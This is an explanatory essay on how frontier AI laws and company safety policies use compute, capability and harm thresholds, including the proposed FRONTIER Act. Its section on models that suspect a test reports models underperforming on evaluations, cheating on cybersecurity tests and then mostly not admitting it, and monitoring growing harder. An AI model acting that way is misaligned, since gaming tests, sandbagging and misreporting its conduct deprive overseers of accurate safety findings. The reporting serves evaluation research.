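Distillation is another way for a capable model to stay below a threshold. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to generate many answers and trains a smaller "student" model on them. Suppose a teacher with one trillion parameters generates one trillion tokens. This takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 in total. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on those tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^12 operations, or 3 × 10^23. The sum is 2.3 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the EU threshold, unless the regulator also counts the teacher's training compute.

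The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered a distilled model if its compute cost more than $5 million, according to an article on JD Supra. The amended definition of a frontier model mentions only the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The thresholds also ignore the compute that a model uses to answer questions after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. A model uses about 100 times as much compute to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning as to write 1,000, and the extra reasoning may let it solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute doesn't change. For this reason, Epoch AI didn't use its test-score method on reasoning models. It thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below 10^25.

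The EU can at least designate models like these one at a time, but California has no equivalent power. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

### Harmless models above the threshold

Some of the models a compute threshold catches are outdated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A company that trained an equally capable model with the same compute today would have to notify the Commission, even though anyone can now download better models.

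Others are specialized. Epoch AI's list of models that probably exceed 10^25 includes three video generators: OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. A video generator can do harm, for instance by helping people fake events, but it isn't much use to someone trying to make a toxin. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that it is unclear whether such models count as general-purpose AI under the EU's Act.

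Outsiders also struggle to tell which models are above a threshold. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it found 22 more models that it thinks are below 10^25 but might be above it. It estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold. A developer can easily measure its own compute, but a regulator may have to rely on the developer's figure.

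### How many models will cross

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They start with the total compute used for AI and assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the forecast. They then assume that training released models takes 40% of the total compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

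Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, and they assume this pattern roughly continues. Their guess for the largest model's share ranges from 5% to 50%. They ran a simulation 1,000 times, each time drawing models at random until they had used up the compute for each size range.

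The table gives median results, with 90% intervals in parentheses. The first two count columns are running totals, and the last covers only models released that year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
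| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 around the middle of 2025. That fits well with Kumar and Manning's median forecasts of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI separately projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, which is also within Kumar and Manning's range.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within the 90% interval. This supports the method less than it seems to, because they built the model using data from the same years. Their data also leave out many less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low, especially for a threshold far behind the frontier. But some of the models will never be on sale in Europe, so 165 isn't a forecast of the Commission's caseload.

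Even so, the numbers are far from the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues thought a compute threshold suited best. In the example of the hundred systems, the filter did better than reviewing everything because it saved 80 reviews. A fixed filter saves fewer reviews each year as more models cross it.

### Moving the threshold

The obvious fix is to update the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described 10^25 as the Act's initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then making. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026.

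California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to change the state's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The benefits of AI aren't among the listed factors. Only the legislature can act on the recommendations.

Neither body has to weigh innovation against risk if its job is only to locate the frontier. But while the growing compute used by leading models is a reason to raise the threshold, each dangerous ability also takes less compute every year, which is a reason to lower it. Raising it spares more harmless models and misses more dangerous ones. An official who has to choose between those errors still has to compare the burden of regulation with the harm it prevents, although once every year or so rather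 than for every model.

The regulator could avoid that choice with a threshold that moves automatically. Kumar and Manning describe one that, for the next three months, would cover any new model at least a tenth as large as the largest existing model. The advantage, shown in the last column of the table, is that the count stays at about 15 a year. Someone would have to choose the one-tenth ratio, but updating the threshold after that would require no balancing.

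A relative threshold rises as the largest training runs grow, but a model doesn't become safer because another company has trained a bigger one. Kumar and Manning report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If the threshold starts at 10^26 operations and rises fourfold a year, it reaches 1.6 × 10^27 after two years. If an ability took 10^26 operations at the start and needs two-thirds less compute each year, a developer could by then achieve it with 1.1 × 10^25, less than a hundredth of the new threshold.

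A relative threshold makes more sense if the danger comes from a model being ahead of everyone else's defenses. Hospitals and software companies may have adapted to last year's models but not to this year's. A relative threshold would still be awkward for developers, who couldn't be sure at the start of a long training run whether the model would be above the threshold at the end.

### Regulating the company

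*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. The trigger could be a company's spending on AI research and development. The EU's Digital Markets Act similarly singles out large companies. This approach would address several of the problems above. A company that was already regulated couldn't exempt a model by distilling it or by shifting computing from training to use.

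The state laws' heavier duties depend on revenue as well as compute, but revenue is an odd measure of danger. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors and trained the most capable model in the world would have only the lighter duties if it had almost no sales. New York's original law would have treated it as a large developer once it had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, but the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

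The revenue test makes more sense as a way to limit the cost of regulation. California's findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and an analysis for the California State Assembly records that legislators raised the figure from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits. An official can apply the $500 million test by reading a company's accounts, but legislators choosing the figure had to decide how much safety to give up to spare smaller developers the expense.

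A spending test would match the danger more closely and would catch the start-up. It would still miss a small team that builds something dangerous for little money, and whoever set the amount would have to decide how many such teams to leave unregulated.

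## Can a threshold based on capabilities do without weighing?

A small team that builds a dangerous model for little money would fall below the limits of both a compute threshold and a spending test. A capability threshold could cover that model because it depends on what the model can do. But capabilities are harder to establish than training compute, which a developer can look up. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes experiments, and people can disagree about what the experiments mean.

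### From a threat to a safeguard

A company that uses a capability threshold first describes a threat, such as a small group that wants to spread a known disease. It then works out which ability would let a model help that group, perhaps by supplying expertise the group lacks. It tests for that ability and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If so, the company must put particular safeguards in place.

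Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a capability threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The safeguards for such a model include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and precautions against theft of the model.

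None of this depends on how useful the model is, and the safeguards can preserve much of the benefit. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, so antibiotic researchers might be able to keep using the model as before. A mistaken finding therefore does less damage here than under a ban.

Koessler and colleagues noticed that companies setting these thresholds in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a disaster, and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict if other factors make a disaster unlikely.

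### How much help is significant?

Anthropic has a higher threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed this threshold if it significantly helped threat actors, such as expert teams, make weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. Two months later, the company assessed Claude Opus 4.7. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes its conclusion that many models already gave such help if the words were taken "at face value". Anthropic still found that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because a literal reading didn't match the risk the policy addressed.

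Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May 2026, and it now depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds. That is clearer, but someone still has to judge whether the model is a good enough substitute. This judgment is about how much the model would help a weapons maker, so it needn't involve the model's benefits. The Opus 4.7 finding is more worrying because Anthropic applied the threshold's purpose instead of its wording, which is how Schauer's restaurant manager would treat a rule of thumb.

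Deciding how much evidence is enough to apply a capability threshold can involve weighing benefits. Anterola and colleagues report trials in which Claude Opus 4 raised people's scores on a biological planning task by a factor of 1.82. Opus 4.5 raised them by a factor of 1.97, just below the mark of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. Reviewers then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise.

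Companies often deal with this uncertainty by assuming that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic provisionally treated Opus 4 as having crossed the lower threshold, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having crossed a similar one without "definitive evidence" that it had. But a company must still decide how likely a crossing has to be before it makes this assumption. Suppose the chance is 5%, and leaving the safeguards off a model that has crossed would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm of leaving them off is then 5 units, so the company should use the safeguards if they deprive honest biologists of 2 units of benefit, but not if they deprive them of 10. A company that reasoned this way would demand stronger evidence before restricting a more useful model, even though the wording of the threshold hadn't changed.

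A developer could avoid this weighing by fixing the burden of proof in advance. For example, it could require the safeguards unless it could show that the chance that a model had crossed the threshold was below 1%. Anthropic took a step in this direction in 2024, when it revised its policy to require a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. The same revision dropped the tests the company had specified beforehand, on the grounds that they might miss new risks or be too cautious. Developers of a borderline model therefore had to argue that it was safe without a fixed score to judge it against.

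In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that borderline findings are still "a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides. He thinks most of these decisions are good, including the finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biological threshold, but he disputes the company's finding on automated research.

That threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under the February 2026 definition, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic has since revised the definition twice. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI.

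The July revision settled a case that the earlier wording had left unclear. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI's help, and AI keeps it at the old pace. That doubles the rate of progress but does not cross the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and here progress might just continue steadily. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times and perhaps as much as 3 times, though the estimate was for a stronger model than Mythos 5.2. Whether such a speedup crosses the threshold depends heavily on what one compares it with.

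Anterola and colleagues propose a more exact version that would also fit OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds. A company would cross the threshold if its models improved at five times the old rate for at least three months. This produces 15 months' worth of progress in three, a gain of 12 months. Anthropic's threshold, double the old rate for a year, also gives a gain of 12 months, so the two roughly match.

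They applied the threshold to Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. On an index that combines many tests, the model scored 16 points higher than an Anthropic model released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the old rate of 16.4, which didn't cross the threshold. Anyone with the scores and release dates can repeat the calculation without considering what the models are good for. However, the calculation can only detect an acceleration that has already happened, and it doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration.

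### Why Anthropic began to weigh benefits

Before February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It withdrew that commitment in version 3 of the policy, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow those recommendations alone.

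The stated reason is a collective action problem. The public cares about the total risk from all developers, and if a careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI development moves. The developer that paused may also lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Suppose three developers each create a 2% chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 6%. If one stops, the total should fall to about 4%. The pause would make the world less safe only if the combined risk from the other two rose by more than 2 percentage points. That could happen if the paused company's research had been protecting everyone, but it isn't obvious that it would. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation hasn't arisen yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

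Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. This is a balancing test, although the thresholds still determine which safeguards the company plans.

The company may sometimes justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models would create much of the risk anyway. It calls this a marginal risk analysis. If it uses this argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and say what it has done to alert the public. If the argument is a major part of the justification, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the report.

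Anthropic has kept stricter commitments for two situations, both involving a model that crosses the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither commitment has an exception for very useful models, but neither applies in a close race with careless competitors, which may be when the danger is greatest.

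But every developer can use the same excuse. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if companies take competitors' expected risks into account, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. They also argued that setting a limit in advance prevents a company from rationalizing a risk later. A risk report, by contrast, comes after the company has spent heavily on a model and is eager to sell it.

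Anthropic's old commitment also required weighing, since somebody had to decide what level of risk was "acceptable". The new policy at least requires the company to publish its reasoning, and to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky. But the new policy also allows the company to appeal to the benefits of a particular model, which the old one ruled out once the company had found the remaining risk unacceptable.

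Anthropic can also change the policy again, which is the problem Schauer saw with rules made and applied by the same body. It issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, although the board has to approve each change and the company publishes a list of the changes.

### Other companies and the EU's code

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take competitors into account. Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses the idea of marginal risk, and that Google DeepMind states in its September 2025 framework that its precautions will protect society effectively only if other developers take similar ones. The capability thresholds themselves are defined in terms of abilities and harms, without reference to benefits.

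| Company | Lower threshold for biological weapons | What the evaluator must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | How much help is significant |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | How much better the help is than in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How much harm would follow |

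OpenAI's comparison with 2021 matters because a moving baseline can hide a growing risk. Suppose a company may not raise the chance of a biological attack by more than 2 percentage points compared with the best model already available. Ten companies in turn could each raise it by 1 point, and all of them would comply even though the chance had risen by 10 points. With a baseline fixed in 2021, the third company would exceed the limit. A company that relies on marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model is using a moving baseline again.

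A capability threshold also gives no protection against dangers it doesn't cover. Evaluators tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as above its policy's threshold for cyberattacks and added safeguards. Anthropic had no such threshold, having dropped the category in February.

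Anthropic initially kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to cybersecurity firms so that they could fix important software, as Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Mythos* (2026). The more dangerous model got the tighter restrictions, even though it had not crossed a capability threshold. Case-by-case judgment worked well here, but a different company might have judged differently.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, combines thresholds with a decision about acceptable risk. Signatories define levels of risk, normally in terms of capabilities, and allow a safety margin. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Since each developer proposes its own criteria, its view of the benefits could still affect which risks it accepts.

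### Measuring the harm in dollars

A company or regulator could try to avoid words like "significantly" by setting a fixed limit on expected harm. It would estimate how much damage a model would do on average and compare that with the limit.

Koessler and colleagues describe three usual ways to set the acceptable level of risk. Regulators can look at the risks people already accept, for instance by driving, copy other industries, or compare costs and benefits. Among the regulators they discuss, the highest acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

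Maritime regulators weighed benefits systematically. They used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation produces for each death, then applied the same ratio to ships. This method would be hard to copy for AI. If a model helps discover a new antibiotic, the drug may be worth far more to patients than the model's developer earns from it.

Expected harm may also be the wrong thing to limit. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the limit for an accident that kills 10 people is a chance of one in 100,000 per year, or 0.0001 expected deaths. For an accident that kills 100, the limit is one in 10 million, or 0.00001 expected deaths, which is ten times lower. A regulator who especially fears very large AI disasters might want a similar rule.

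Anterola and colleagues show how an expected-harm threshold for cyberattacks could work. For each kind of attack, they calculate

added harm = extra attacks × chance of success × harm per success

The estimate for ransomware against large companies starts with 50,000 attacks a year and assumes that public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds 10%, or 5,000. It assumes a 60% chance of success, based on the model's 6 completions in 10 attempts, and $4 million in harm per successful attack. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

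The table adds up ten kinds of attack in this way. It then estimates the harm if the company gives access only to customers it has vetted.

| Kind of attack | Added harm per year with public access | Exposure left with vetted access | Added harm per year with vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $26.4 billion | 0.1% | $0.03 billion |
| Email fraud, and ransomware against small firms | $23.3 billion | 0.5% | $0.12 billion |
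| Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $18.0 billion | 0.9% | $0.16 billion |
| Unknown software flaws and attacks through suppliers | $0.24 billion | 4.5% | $0.01 billion |
| Attacks on infrastructure or whole countries | $0.01 billion | 9% | Less than $0.01 billion |
| Total | $67.9 billion | | $0.32 billion |

They compare the totals with $1 billion, a figure they borrow from California's definition of catastrophic risk. The total for public access is $67.9 billion, so safeguards would have to cut the harm to less than about 1.5% of that to get below the threshold. The total for vetted access appears to be below it.

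Most of the inputs are guesses, as the paper acknowledges. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, but the true figure could easily be $100 billion or $1 trillion. The percentages for vetted access aren't based on any measurements. California's $1 billion figure refers to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is mostly the sum of many small crimes.

A more basic problem is that the result hardly depends on the capability test. The test affects only the $18 billion from attacks on large firms. If the model had failed all ten attempts, the total would still have been $49.9 billion, about 50 times the limit. A regulator who applied this threshold literally would restrict public access to much weaker models too. Anterola and colleagues instead propose requiring extra safeguards once a model's rate of completing the simulated attack is distinguishable from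 zero, and they say this rule would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

Their rule has a statistical flaw. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single lucky attempt won't satisfy it. But with the method they choose, even 1 success in 10 attempts gives an interval that starts at about 0.3%. One success is therefore always enough to satisfy the rule, and a company that wanted more certainty would have to set the minimum higher than zero.

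The calculation also leaves out defense. A model that finds software flaws for criminals can also find them for the people who fix them. If defensive uses cancelled 75% of the harm in the first two rows of the table, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. A harm threshold that ignores these uses may restrict a model that makes people safer overall, but one that includes them counts a benefit in a test that was supposed to measure only harm. The regulator could reasonably count prevented cyberattacks and ignore cheaper software, since the threshold is about safety, but it would still be comparing good effects with bad ones in each case.

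Risk is even harder to estimate in biology, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check an estimate against experience. The closest thing to a test of the whole process, from planning to release, is a set of trials that only Anthropic runs and outsiders can't replicate. Anterola and colleagues therefore don't propose a number. Koessler and colleagues also distrust current risk estimates. They would let a company keep a capability threshold that those estimates suggest is too lax, if the capabilities offer substantial benefits. Deciding whether to keep such a threshold still requires weighing risks against benefits.

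### When the model suspects a test

All of these thresholds depend on tests that reveal what a model can do. Developers can also monitor a model while people use it, but several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Models are also getting better at noticing when they are being tested.

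When a model notices that it is being tested, the result sometimes changes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's own audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

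Those audits tested behavior rather than dangerous abilities, but the same problem could affect capability tests. A model that recognizes a biological weapons trial might perform below its ability, and Anterola and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for Opus 4.6's lower result. The company would then conclude that the model was below the threshold when it was above it.

Cheating can cause the opposite error by making a model look more capable than it is. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each. All five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online, and when asked, they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI treats its cheating rates as minimum figures because its monitor may have missed some cases. However, a model that breaks out of a test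 to get the answer has shown a dangerous ability of another kind.

A test result also depends on how hard the evaluators try. In the simulated network attack, allowing models ten times as much text to work with improved their results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt might succeed with a larger text budget, and real attackers can set their own budgets. A threshold therefore has to specify the budget, and a larger budget makes the test more expensive and puts more models over the threshold.

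Because the results leave so much room for interpretation, it matters who interprets them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that independent experts with access to confidential information should check companies' safety claims and be able to choose their own criteria. An auditor with no stake in a model's sales would have less reason to let the model's benefits influence the finding. Anthropic's policy guarantees a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model above the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's oversight trust can request a review in other cases. Otherwise, the company itself decides whether its model has crossed a threshold.

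## What must a government show before it can stop a model?

If companies decide for themselves whether their models are too dangerous, the public has to trust them. A law could instead let the government stop a model over the company's objections, but it would have to specify what the government must show first. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is the most detailed American attempt at such a law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, and Congress has not passed it.

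The bill uses a compute threshold to decide which developers it covers and a balancing test to decide whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. The power to stop a model depends on a separate harm threshold.

### Who the bill covers

The bill covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning. The heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

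| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside verifier to assess its safeguards continually |

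The company with the antibiotics model and $400 million in revenue has only the lighter duties in California, but it would be a large developer under this bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI. The start-up that raised $5 billion and sold almost nothing would still have only the lightest duties, because a large developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them, but only Congress could lower them. This is odd, because the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold.

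The bill as introduced would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. This bar has no compute threshold, so states couldn't impose such duties even on a developer whose largest model used 5 × 10^25 operations and who therefore has no duties under the federal bill. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objected to an even broader bar in the June draft from which this bill grew. He considered the draft the best federal framework for AI safety so far, but thought that its effect on state laws made it worse than nothing.

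That part of the bill is changing. In November, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, but had not published the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The other clauses may change too.

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September that the bill would get a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress. Unless the current Congress passes the bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, Crowell & Moring (2026) sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but considers their scope and timing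 uncertain while different parties control Congress and the White House.

### Benefits that outweigh the risks

The FRONTIER Act would require an outside verifier to report, at least every six months, on whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Act defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This is a balancing test, which the verifier would apply to each company's models.

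Suppose the antibiotics model has a 30% chance of leading to a drug that saves 10,000 lives, which is 3,000 lives saved on average. Without safeguards, it also has a 1% chance of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people, which is 1,000 deaths on average. The benefits outweigh the risk, so the company could meet the definition without any safeguards.

Now suppose a filter on dangerous requests would halve the chance of an attack, saving 500 lives on average, and would slow honest research enough to cost 20. The filter is obviously worth having. A court deciding whether the company had been careless would probably compare the 500 with the 20. The bill's definition compares the model's total benefits with its total risk, so it doesn't require the filter. (The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for safety frameworks might.)

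A less useful model would need stronger safeguards. If its drug would save only 1,000 lives, the expected benefit would be 300 lives, and the developer would have to reduce the chance of the same attack from 1% to below 0.3%. Under a capability threshold, two equally dangerous models need the same safeguards, even if one is more useful.

The definition is also lopsided, because it counts any anticipated benefit but only catastrophic harms. The bill doesn't define benefits, so the verifier would have to decide whether to count the developer's profits, or a drug that a rival's model would probably have found a month later.

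A company that fails this test can often carry on. It must tell the verifier and the government how it plans to respond, and publish the verifier's report with sensitive details removed. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for things like refusing to hire a verifier or denying it access, but none for having safeguards that fail the balancing test, although the Under Secretary must write rules about when corrective action is mandatory. The verifier, however, can lose its license if models it assessed turn out to have inadequate safeguards and it hadn't warned anyone.

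### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The harm threshold for stopping a model is the bill's definition of catastrophic risk: a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

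The figures come from California's SB 53. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft used the same figures (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Anthropic also recommends a definition in line with California's.

In California, the definition determines which risks a developer has to plan for and report. If the figures are too low, the developer does some unnecessary planning and reporting. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same figures determine when the government may shut a model down, so a mistake is much more serious. Lawmakers who copied the figures from a reporting law may not have asked whether they were right for a prohibition.

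Some large harms don't count toward the threshold. If criminals used a model to steal $2,000 from each of a million people in separate frauds, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, even if a cyberattack caused it.

More importantly, the definition has no figure for probability, unlike aviation's risk threshold. It fixes the severity, but an official has to decide what chance is "material".

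That decision is hard to make without considering what would be lost by stopping the model. Suppose that suspending the antibiotics model for 45 days would delay research and lead to 10 deaths on average. If the suspension would prevent an attack that might kill 100,000 people, it is worthwhile when the chance of the attack is above 10 ÷ 100,000, or 0.01%. If the attack would kill 60, the chance has to be above 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%. Both attacks are above the 50-person line, but the minimum probability that justifies suspension is different for each. An official could sensibly call a smaller chance material when the possible disaster is larger, and still be considering only the harm the model might do. An official who also demanded a larger chance before stopping a very useful model would be balancing harm against benefits, even though the bill's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention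 benefits.

### An emergency order

Section 8 of the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order can cover the model's development, its release or the company's internal use of it. A narrower order could, for instance, restrict certain customers or require a particular safeguard.

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a technical assessment must apply them. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary could avoid the technical assessment by not publishing them. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement.

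The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The company normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem before the order, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, the company has until March 11 to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days, until April 10, to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary or someone the Secretary chose decides whether it has. The provisional order expires on April 15 at the latest. If the Secretary makes the full finding by then, a final order can keep the model suspended for another 90 days, until July 14. The Secretary can renew the final order, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

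Before the final order, the company can challenge the provisional order in court only by arguing that the law is unconstitutional. In this example, it might wait 45 days before it can go to court on any other grounds. The federal district court in Washington can then set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The suspension continues during the case unless the court pauses it. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

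The order also applies to modified versions of the model and, by default, to later models that learn largely from its outputs. The developer couldn't avoid the order by distilling the suspended model into a smaller one, even if the new model used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

Section 8 doesn't mention a model's benefits. The Secretary doesn't have to consider them when making the finding, and must lift the order once the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of how useful it is. But the section says the Secretary "may" issue an order, so a Secretary could decline to suspend a very useful model, or restrict only some of its uses. A company might also argue in court that ignoring the benefits was arbitrary. The government could reply that Congress made the finding depend on risk alone.

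The bill's two tests can therefore give different results for the same model. Even without safeguards, the antibiotics model passes the verifier's balancing test, because saving 3,000 lives outweighs an expected loss of 1,000. But a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people could easily be a material risk of killing more than 50, so the Secretary could still suspend the model.

The verifier might not even have to warn the Secretary of an imminent catastrophic risk if the model's benefits outweigh it. The bill requires a referral, within 72 hours, only if the model fails the balancing test in a way that poses such a risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office leaves out the balancing test and describes the duty as applying whenever a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, which may be what the sponsors meant. As written, the bill excludes benefits from the decision to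 stop a model but lets them remove the verifier's duty to refer it. That duty also covers only very large developers, while the Secretary's power covers every frontier developer.

One defense of using a threshold for a shutdown and balancing for a verifier's opinion is that an emergency is a bad time to estimate the value of future antibiotics, while a verifier has months to do it. A mistaken suspension also ends fairly soon, unless the Secretary keeps renewing it.

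### Asking a judge first

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a different approach in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The company would be subject to these rules, so its views on how easily a government should be able to stop a model deserve some skepticism. The proposed compute threshold of 10^25 operations is lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Anthropic also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

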